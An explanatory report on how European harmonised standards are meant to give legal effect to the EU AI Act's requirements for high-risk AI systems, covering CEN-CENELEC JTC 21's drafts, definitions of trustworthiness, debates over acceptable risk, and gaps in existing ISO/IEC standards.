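# Trustworthiness requirements in European AI standards: ethics, robustness and explicability

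## How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws. Most of the Act's technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, policing and border control, or in certain regulated products. The main duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer duties.

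For these systems, the Act specifies the required results but not how to achieve them. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no threshold or test. The technical detail comes from standards, which experts from industry, public bodies and civil society negotiate until they reach consensus. EU law has regulated products such as lifts and toys this way for decades, under rules now called the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act belongs to the same product safety system, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the first standard for the Act, starts from that premise.

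Providers don't have to use these standards. A company may devise its own tests for Article 15 and argue its case before the national authority that polices the market. A harmonised standard, meaning a European standard developed in response to a formal request from the European Commission, offers an easier route. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority then has to disprove conformity, which it can still do with good evidence. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about human oversight.

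Applying harmonised standards is voluntary, but for biometric systems the choice affects whether the provider needs an external audit. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, in full. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor with official status, must examine the system.

### What the Act requires

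The standards for high-risk systems answer to nine articles:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider runs a continuous process, over the system's whole life, to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10, data governance: training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider writes up, before sale, the evidence that the system complies.
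- Article 12, record-keeping: the system automatically logs events while it operates.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers must be able to interpret the output, and they receive instructions for use.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps it.
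- Article 17, quality management: the provider maintains documented policies and procedures for complying with the Act.
- Article 43, conformity assessment: the provider, or a notified body, checks the system against the requirements before it goes on the market.

EU lawyers call Articles 9 to 15 essential requirements. These articles concern the system, Article 17 concerns the organisation behind it, and Article 43 concerns the procedure for checking the system.

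### The organisations that write the standards

The EU recognises three European standards organisations: CEN, which covers most fields, CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC alone and instructed them to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must give it the status of a national standard without alteration, so the same text is published under the prefix DIN EN in Germany and SIST EN in Slovenia.

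In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21. Its remit is to adopt international standards where suitable ones exist and to write European ones where EU law or European needs require them. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for a JTC 21 task group. Trade unions, consumer groups and small-business associations had their own representatives at the meeting.

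Five working groups share the work. Working Group 1 advises on strategy and looks for contradictions between the other groups' texts. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Working Group 3, on engineering, handles datasets, bias and the evaluation of computer vision and language systems. Working Group 4 covers "foundational and societal aspects", including the competence of AI ethicists and the robustness of AI systems. Working Group 5 covers cybersecurity.

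### From request to citation

The process starts with a standardisation request, which a standards organisation may refuse. In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI, M/593, which they accepted. On 23 June 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request kept the same subjects but tied them to the final wording of the Act, and it set a new deadline after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. Their drafts now carry both request numbers.

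M/613 lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It also requires harmonised standards to contain, where applicable, methods for verification, validation and testing, with "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods" for assessing compliance. This requirement is hard to meet for a principle such as human oversight, and it causes much of the difficulty in the AI standards.

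JTC 21 then drafts the standard. An agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lets CEN adopt international standards whole, but for the AI Act the Commission allows this only where the international text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and values. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, did not meet this condition because its goals differ from those of Article 17, so JTC 21 had to write a separate European standard. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft.

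The Commission strongly influences the content of the standards it requests. At the Copenhagen meeting, it confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the draft went out for public comment and again after publication. In 2025, for example, it reviewed the working text of the cybersecurity standard and listed improvements needed before the standard could give rise to a presumption of conformity. ETUC reported that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

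The next stage is the public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies publish the draft in their own countries and collect comments. Anyone in a member country may comment. The first AI standard to reach this stage was prEN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, which has no legal effect. Each draft carries a warning on its cover that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard.

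After the enquiry, the working group resolves the comments, and the national members ordinarily hold a formal vote on the final text. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of an October 2025 decision by CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations may publish the delayed AI standards without a separate formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary.

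Adoption turns a prEN into an EN, but does not yet bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission must first judge whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference, meaning only its number and title, in the Official Journal. The standards bodies sell the full text.

By December 2026, one AI standard had completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The process took a little under a year from the opening of the enquiry to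 legal effect, not counting the earlier drafting.

This first citation may have limited legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". But in M/613 the Commission describes the Act's presumption of conformity as concerning Articles 9 to 15, so it is unclear how far the presumption extends to the quality management system required by Article 17. An authority would presumably still hesitate to fault a provider for following a standard that the Commission had assessed and cited. Even a perfect quality management system does not by itself show that the provider's AI system is accurate, robust or open to human oversight.

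### Annex Z and the verbs of a standard

An annex at the back of a standard shows which legal requirements the standard covers by matching its clauses to the articles of the law. This annex is generally called Annex Z (Annex ZA in the AI drafts), and the Commission cannot cite a standard that lacks one. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed in the annex. If the annex leaves out one paragraph of an article, a provider can follow every clause of a cited standard and still have no presumption of conformity with that paragraph.

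The verbs in a standard's clauses show what is required. Under the drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with ISO, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a provider can decline and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. JTC 21 applies these rules even to wording taken from the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment, and the committee's drafts change "may" to "can" because "may" in a standard would give the system permission to adapt.

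The enquiry draft on logging, in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, shows how a legal requirement becomes a clause in a standard. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The draft's first "shall" clause on logging capabilities repeats nearly all of this and adds little. The next clause requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs by looking at the hazardous situations already identified. If a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify and attribute that harm. This gives an auditor something more specific to check than whether traceability is "appropriate".

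Not everything in a standard binds in this way. Annexes labelled "informative" contain explanation and advice but no requirements. In CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), the annex on fundamental rights is informative. So is Annex ZA, although the draft calls it an integral part of the document. Whole documents can be informative too. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report, which StandICT.eu lists as *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, to explain how the AI standards fit together. Following it will bring no presumption of conformity.

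### The standards as they stood in December 2026

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards authorities on Portail Qualité, is the fullest list of JTC 21's work. In July 2026 it listed 18 published documents and 35 under development, most of which are not harmonised standards for the AI Act.

prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", is the hardest entry to track because JTC 21 has rearranged it. In late 2025 it had two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and accuracy and robustness were no longer listed. Those two subjects returned the next month as new parts. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project start date for Part 4, on accuracy,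 and DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness.

Some listings and drafts still reflect the old arrangement and can mislead readers. DIN lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry uses the new title, "Transparency". The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard cites Part 1 by its former, longer title, although the Part 1 draft from the same month covers only logging. The drafters will have to correct that reference because the risk management standard makes some of the cited document's content binding.

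The table gives the latest recorded stage of each standard. A separate standard covers cybersecurity, and iTeh Standards lists its draft as *prEN 18282*.

| Number | Subject | Article | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry; draft of May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
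| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Submitted to public enquiry, 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft; German edition dated September 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project opened 4 August 2026 | DIN |
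| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Project opened 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft issued mid-2026 | iTeh Standards |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Under development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The table has no row for Article 11, on technical documentation, because the Commission did not request a separate standard for it. The draft standard on logging, for example, has its own clause on documentation. Several other standards support those in the table but do not cover a whole article. They include an international standard on the format of logs (ISO/IEC 24970) and a European one on evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281).

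Robustness and accuracy are among the least advanced subjects. Working Group 4 had a text on both in late 2025 and expected it to go to enquiry in February 2026, but the two projects that now cover them did not open until August 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The standardisation request, as the Commission adopted it, expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the two projects opened.

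## What trustworthiness means, from ethical principles to legal requirements

prEN 18229, a draft that JTC 21 keeps rearranging, is titled "AI trustworthiness framework". Article 1 of the AI Act names the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of the law's purposes, but Article 3, which defines the Act's terms, does not define "trustworthy". The word entered EU law from a 2019 ethics document. International standards bodies had their own definition, from information technology, which overlaps with the ethics document's meaning less than the shared word suggests.

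### Trust, compliance and acceptable risk

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of whoever or whatever people trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) defines trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, at some risk and without certainty about that party's intentions. Surveys can measure this willingness but not whether the trust is well placed, which depends on how trustworthy the other party is.

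People may rely on a system that doesn't deserve it, and a group that has suffered discrimination may have good reason to distrust an institution that everyone else accepts. A law can require trustworthiness but can't guarantee trust, and efforts to make an institution more trustworthy can even reduce trust. Laux and colleagues recount that when the UK introduced annual reports to Parliament on the use of laboratory animals, the extra transparency seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry.

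Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trusted or trustworthy. On this view, people can rely on an AI system but not trust it, because it has functions but no intentions. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) illustrates the difference with a hospital whose complete, up-to-date procedures make it reliable. A patient may still not trust the hospital if they doubt that the staff care or will follow the procedures faithfully.

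Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, takes a view of trustworthiness that is easier to turn into a standard. A system is trustworthy if it meets a set of commitments tied to its intended use, on matters such as accuracy, fairness or explanation. The provider documents each commitment and the extent to which the system will meet it.

One of Ferrario's cases illustrates the difference between trustworthiness and legal compliance. A certified system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, the provider spends about a month retraining the model overnight, adding fairness constraints and changing the explanations. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become too uninformative for clinicians to use with patients' families, and some clinicians stop trusting the system. It is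 still certified, although it may no longer fulfil a commitment that mattered to its users. The Act may require a new assessment here, but somebody first has to notice the problem and classify the change. A system can also meet every legal requirement but fail on something the law doesn't cover.

Acceptable risk is a narrower idea than trustworthiness. Calling a risk acceptable means judging that the harm remaining after safety measures is tolerable. A system could pass that test and still give the people it affects no way to question its output. The judgement also depends on who makes it, and a provider, a regulator and a patient may well disagree.

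### Two definitions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed to advise it on AI strategy, wrote the ethics document. The group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, so legal compliance is only one of three components. "Robust" has a broader meaning here than in Article 15 because it covers a system's social environment as well as its technical performance.

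The other definition comes from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, collected contributions on the subject, identified their common elements and then proposed that wording. ISO and IEC had already applied the definition to AI in a technical report of May 2020, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, a summary on a software quality website.

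An employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants expects a quick and consistent ranking, while the applicants expect equal treatment. Both are stakeholders, and the ISO/IEC definition has no rule for choosing between their expectations. It also sets no minimum, so a poor tool can meet the expectations of applicants who have learned to expect little. The Expert Group's definition does set a minimum, because its ethical principles apply regardless of what anyone expects. But it offers no test, so an auditor can't measure whether a system is "ethical", whereas the ISO/IEC vocabulary makes measurement and objective evidence part of what "verifiable" means.

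The vocabulary also lists fifteen example characteristics that can make something trustworthy, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, security and usability. Fairness and well-being are not among them. The list is open, so a committee may add them, but it has to argue for the addition.

The ISO/IEC definition is much easier to use for drafters who have to meet M/613's requirement for verifiable criteria. But the requirements that the standards have to support owe more to the Expert Group, so JTC 21 has to write verifiable tests for ideas that began as ethical principles.

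### From four principles to a checklist

The Expert Group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means being open enough about a system and its decisions for people to contest them. The group accepted that the principles can conflict, sometimes with no ethically acceptable trade-off. In those cases, it said, nobody should develop or use the system in that form.

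It then turned the principles into seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: AI systems support people in making informed decisions, and people can oversee the systems.
- Technical robustness and safety: systems are accurate, reliable, secure and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations protect personal data and control the quality of data and access to it.
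- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and receive explanations suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: systems avoid unfair bias and are accessible to people with disabilities, and developers involve stakeholders throughout the life cycle.
- Societal and environmental well-being: systems benefit everyone, including future generations, and developers consider the effects on society, the environment and other living beings.
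- Accountability: auditors can examine algorithms, data and design processes, and people have access to redress.

The guidelines came with a draft list of questions for checking a system against these requirements. More than 350 stakeholders took part in its pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) page. The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020. Developers and deployers can use it as a document or as a web tool.

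The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is deliberately flexible, letting organisations pick the elements relevant to their system and add others. This makes it a sensible aid for a design team, but two companies can both complete it after answering different questions, and no outsider has to look at the answers. A harmonised standard can't work this way, because when a provider claims to have followed one, an authority has to know what the provider has done.

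### What the AI Act kept

The Act mentions the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but impose no duties. Recital 7 says that the Act's rules should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", a weaker term than the Expert Group's "requirements". It also encourages standards organisations, among others, to consider these principles. Recital 165 encourages providers, including those of high-risk systems, to voluntarily adopt further requirements from the guidelines.

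The binding rules are in the articles, and no official table links them to both the principles and the standards. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) describes the lack of common terminology and a detailed mapping as an added difficulty for providers and deployers. *Comparison and Analysis of 3 Key AI Documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) compared the proposed Act with ALTAI and ISO/IEC 42001.

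The table below pairs principles with requirements as the Expert Group did. Its links between articles and standards mostly follow *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Matching requirements to articles is a judgement about subject matter, and several rows fit only partly.

| Principle | Expert Group's requirement | Article of the AI Act | Standard |
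|---|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | 14 (oversight only) | prEN 18229-3 |
| Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety | 9 and 15 | prEN 18228, prEN 18229-4, prEN 18229-5, prEN 18282 |
| Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance) | prEN 18284 |
| Explicability | Transparency | 12 and 13 | prEN 18229-1, prEN 18229-2 |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias in data) | prEN 18283, prEN 18284 |
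| Fairness and prevention of harm | Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement for high-risk systems; voluntary codes under Article 95 | None requested in M/613 |
| Fairness | Accountability | 11, 17 and 43 | EN 18286, prEN 18285 |

Articles 8 to 15 have no counterpart to the requirement of societal and environmental well-being, so Ferrario's claim that they implement the seven requirements is too generous. The Act's recitals mention democracy and the environment, but as Ho and Caals observe, its provisions mainly concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool could use far more electricity than it needs and still satisfy every article in the table.

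The rest is mostly voluntary. Article 95 promotes codes of conduct that may cover environmental sustainability. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to request standards on documenting and reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems use, but energy is not among the ten subjects of M/613.

The Act adopts other requirements in part. The Expert Group wanted AI to strengthen people's ability to make their own decisions, whereas Article 14 deals with the people who supervise a system on the deployer's behalf. Letting a loan officer override a credit score addresses the concern of Article 14, even if the applicant gains no control. Privacy is still covered mainly by the GDPR, the EU's separate data protection law. The Act turns accountability into requirements for documentation, quality management and assessment. It also lets people complain to an authority (Article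 85) and gives some of them a right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86), but these rights are not among the provisions that the harmonised standards support.

The requirements that remained did gain legal force. For example, ALTAI can prompt a company to think about logging, but Article 12 of the AI Act makes logging compulsory, and an authority can act if the logs are missing.

### Following non-discrimination through the columns

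Under the Expert Group's principle of fairness, the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared justly across society, people should be free from unfair bias, and anyone should be able to contest a decision and seek redress. An applicant unfairly rejected by the hiring tool could invoke all of this, but a developer would learn very little from it about what to build.

The matching requirement is more practical. The developer should avoid unfair bias, make the tool accessible to people with disabilities and involve stakeholders, presumably including job seekers, throughout its life. The requirement puts less emphasis on the wider question of who gains and who loses from automated hiring, and redress falls under the accountability requirement instead.

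ALTAI turns the requirement into questions. An organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting on them. One question suggested for that assessment, reproduced on the Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights* page on ALTAI, is whether the system might discriminate on grounds such as sex, race, social origin, language or religion. The list of grounds is expressly not exhaustive. ALTAI sets no consequences for an organisation that answers yes or skips the question.

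Article 10 makes the provider responsible for addressing bias before the system goes on the market. The provider must look for biases that could harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures against those it finds. Article 10 has a narrower scope than the Expert Group's work because it is about data, whereas the Expert Group was concerned with the system and the way people build it.

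Unfair treatment can arise even when the training data are sound. For example, an employer might set the tool's cut-off score so high that it excludes most applicants who have taken a career break. The provider would have to catch this through risk management under Article 9 or through monitoring after sale. Accessibility remains a separate duty under Article 16, which the requested standards do not cover, and stakeholder participation is left to voluntary codes.

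The standards are supposed to supply the method. The JRC brief places bias under data governance and calls for criteria for choosing data quality metrics, techniques for checking properties such as representativeness, and evidence that the provider's choices are suitable. If prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 include these, an auditor will be able to ask for specific records.

A general standard is unlikely to set the largest acceptable difference between groups. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that bias depends on context and should be tested in realistic scenarios rather than measured by a single score. They add that standards covering all sectors can't set meaningful thresholds because the tolerance for error differs so much between uses. They propose adding standards for individual sectors. One for clinical decision support, for instance,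 could require a model's confidence estimates to be equally reliable across specified demographic groups. Until a comparable standard exists for hiring, the provider of the hiring tool has to choose and justify the threshold.

### Does the Act confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk?

Laux and colleagues argue that the EU reduced trustworthiness to something much smaller. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than the law as adopted, so each step of the argument needs checking against the final text. It runs roughly as follows:

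1. The EU wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more.
2. To that end, the Act certifies high-risk systems as trustworthy before sale, and the standard it applies is whether their risks are acceptable.
3. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the Act leaves it largely to experts working for the provider.
4. Trustworthiness requires more, namely controls, communication and accountability that continue over time and extend to the institutions using the system.
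5. A system can therefore pass without being trustworthy, and the label may lead people to trust it more than they should.

There is good evidence that the EU wanted to build trust in AI to increase its uptake. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The adopted Act still aims to promote uptake, but *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that it sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. This weakens the charge that the Act is meant to engineer trust. It does not weaken the charge that "trustworthy" is a misleading label for what is checked under the Act.

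The claim that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk rests on the Act's wording. The proposal made conformity assessment the means of ensuring "a high level of trustworthiness", banned practices with "unacceptable" risks, and required the risks remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Article 9 of the final Act keeps that last requirement. Laux and colleagues found many references to acceptability in the Expert Group's ethics guidelines but none in the White Paper, so the narrowing of trustworthiness to acceptable risk may have begun with those guidelines.

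However, a provider has to do more than keep risk low. It must also keep logs, write instructions and make oversight possible, and a fairly harmless high-risk system without logs still fails the requirements. Laux and colleagues could answer that these duties serve the same end, because the proposal justified its mandatory requirements as a way to prevent unacceptable risks. Both points seem right, so acceptable risk explains why the requirements exist but isn't enough to meet them.

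The argument is strongest on who judges what is acceptable. Most providers assess their own systems and have a commercial interest in the result. Where an outside body does the assessment, the proposal let the provider choose and pay that body, which gave it a reason to please the provider. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and authorities, but none for the people affected by a system's decisions. The final Act gives those people the right to complain and to receive explanations, but only after the provider has decided what is acceptable.

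Lawmakers disagreed about the threshold for acceptable risk. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the Commission's approach of reducing risks "as far as possible" with the Parliament's approach of asking what is "reasonably" acceptable. It prefers the Parliament's as the better fit with trustworthiness and proportionate regulation. The final text requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgement.

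The Act accounts for changes over time better than the objection suggests. Providers must monitor their systems after sale. Ferrario explains that a change legally creates a new system, which needs a new assessment, if the provider did not plan for the change in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Certification is therefore not necessarily permanent. However, monitoring checks the system against the same requirements as before, and it gives citizens little information about the hospital or job centre that uses the system.

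Ho and Caals offer the best reply, although they don't frame their article as one. Ferrario only calls the conflation "supposed" in a footnote. On Ho and Caals's reading, the Act creates an environment in which providers, deployers and authorities divide the work of checking AI systems, so that no citizen has to do it alone. A system's risk class determines which "proxies of trustworthiness" it must show. A proxy is an observable sign of something that is hard to observe, as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive safely. Acceptable risk would then be part of the evidence for trustworthiness rather than its definition. They add that the usual proxies are not expected to be adequate in regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the testing of new systems, or in real-world trials, and that the Act makes separate arrangements for both.

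This reply addresses the charge of a conceptual mistake, but it does less to address the imbalance of power between AI companies and the people who depend on them. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, argues that technical trustworthiness makes auditing possible but plays down this imbalance. A provider that judges its own risks has the same power whether the result is called a definition of trustworthiness or a proxy for it. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports a similar criticism from healthcare, where trust depends on relationships between patients and care providers that risk categories don't capture.

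It is still unclear whether the label misleads anyone. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and none of the 33 empirical studies among them had EU citizens as participants.

A proxy is also useful only if it is closely linked to what it stands for. In one experiment from that review, on Japanese nursing care, more respondents trusted an AI-assisted care plan over one made without AI when they heard that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has little or no effect on the outcome. A system with such an ineffective overseer would still meet a standard that only required an overseer to be present. According to the JRC brief, the standard on human oversight should include criteria for testing whether the oversight works, with real people taking part where necessary.

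## The gaps that European bodies found in existing standards

When JTC 21 began work in 2021, ISO and IEC had been writing AI standards for three years in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Since then, European bodies have repeatedly found that these standards cover only part of the AI Act. A requirement can go uncovered for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Five kinds of gap

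A gap is a legal requirement or principle that no existing standard covers in a form fit for showing compliance. The European findings fall into five groups:

- No standard exists: in 2024 the JRC found that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including those based on generative AI.
- The standard addresses the organisation and not the product: ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can hold a certificate for it and still sell an inaccurate system.
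- The standard is too general to test: *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) lists an ISO/IEC overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks among the documents adopted in Europe. The overview is a technical report and sets no requirements, so an auditor can't check a system against it.
- The standard uses a key term in another sense than the law: in ISO/IEC's work on AI, "risk" mostly concerns an organisation's own objectives. In the Act it concerns harm to people.
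- The standards do not fit together: in data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a system learns. This is a problem for the standards on datasets, robustness and cybersecurity alike. If the drafters of each leave it to the others, none of the three will cover it.

A committee can write a missing standard or add detail to one that is too general, but a difference in meaning is harder to fix. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the mismatch over risk as conceptual, so an annex with extra clauses would not resolve it, and the committee has to start again from the law's definition.

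ETUC reported that by December 2025 SC 42 had approved amendments adding generative AI to two of its basic standards, one on terminology and one describing systems that use machine learning. Drafters now have a shared vocabulary for generative AI, so the gap has shifted from terminology to guidance on how providers should test a system.

Some of these gaps were probably unavoidable. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines exclude legal compliance from specifications to avoid creating barriers to trade. SC 42 was also writing for a world market, and it started in 2018, before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

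### What the standards bodies expected in 2020 and 2021

CEN and CENELEC began their own survey of standards before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. They set up a Focus Group on AI in December 2018, according to the Commission's rolling plan for standardisation. In 2020 they responded to the Commission's White Paper on AI, and in September of that year the Focus Group completed a road map for AI standards. Without a draft of the Act, the Focus Group could identify subjects that needed standards, but not the provisions of the Act that existing standards failed to support.

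Bezombes (2021), the Focus Group's co-chair, described the plan that followed from this work in a slide presentation, *AI and Cybersecurity*. He expected most SC 42 standards to become the basis of European ones. He listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as subjects for possible European initiatives, and security with a question mark. He did not list robustness, explicability or governance, which suggests that he expected the international standards to cover them.

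That expectation proved wrong for governance, since the Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. It was partly right for explicability. In 2025 ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that different people need about an AI system. The JRC had said the year before that this text could be a solid foundation if it covered everything the Act requires, including information on risks to individuals and society. JTC 21 would then only have to add requirements. For robustness, ISO/IEC had supplied methods for neural networks, but a general set of requirements for high-risk systems was still missing.

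JTC 21 expanded its work programme in response to the gap in ethics. In December 2025 it was working on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues, and impact assessment for fundamental rights. None of these is among the ten subjects of the Commission's request, M/613, and the standards meant to carry legal effect did not gain a separate text on ethics.

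### Matching standards to the Act by keyword

The JRC made the first detailed comparison of existing standards with the proposed Act. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) examined 22 published and draft standards from ISO/IEC and ETSI. They divided the proposal's eight requirements for high-risk systems and their providers into 24 sub-requirements and drew up keywords for each requirement. The keywords for record-keeping, for example, included "log", "monitor" and "data provenance". A program searched the full text of each standard for these words, and experts then read the matching passages in context to judge their relevance.

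The result was an "operationalisation index", meant to show how far a standard turns an abstract requirement into something observable. For a standard *s* and a requirement *k*, it is a simple fraction:

*O*(*s*, *k*) = sub-requirements of *k* with at least one relevant passage in *s* ÷ all sub-requirements of *k*

Human oversight has three sub-requirements, so a standard with relevant passages on two of them scores 0.67. Nativi and De Nigris classed scores of at least 0.5 but below 0.7 as high, and scores of 0.7 or more as very high. A standard's overall score, *O*, is its average over the requirements on which it scores above zero, so omitting other subjects doesn't lower a specialised standard's score.

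They then combined this score with four other properties in a "suitability index":

*S* = (*w*₁ × *O* + *w*₂ × generality + *w*₃ × compliance + *w*₄ × type + *w*₅ × maturity) ÷ *m*

Generality is higher for a standard that applies across sectors and technologies. Compliance depends on whether a formal process exists for checking that a product follows the standard. A harmonised standard scores higher on type than an international one, and a technical report scores lowest. Maturity is the stage the text has reached. The weights, *w*, lie between 0 and 1, and *m* normalises the result.

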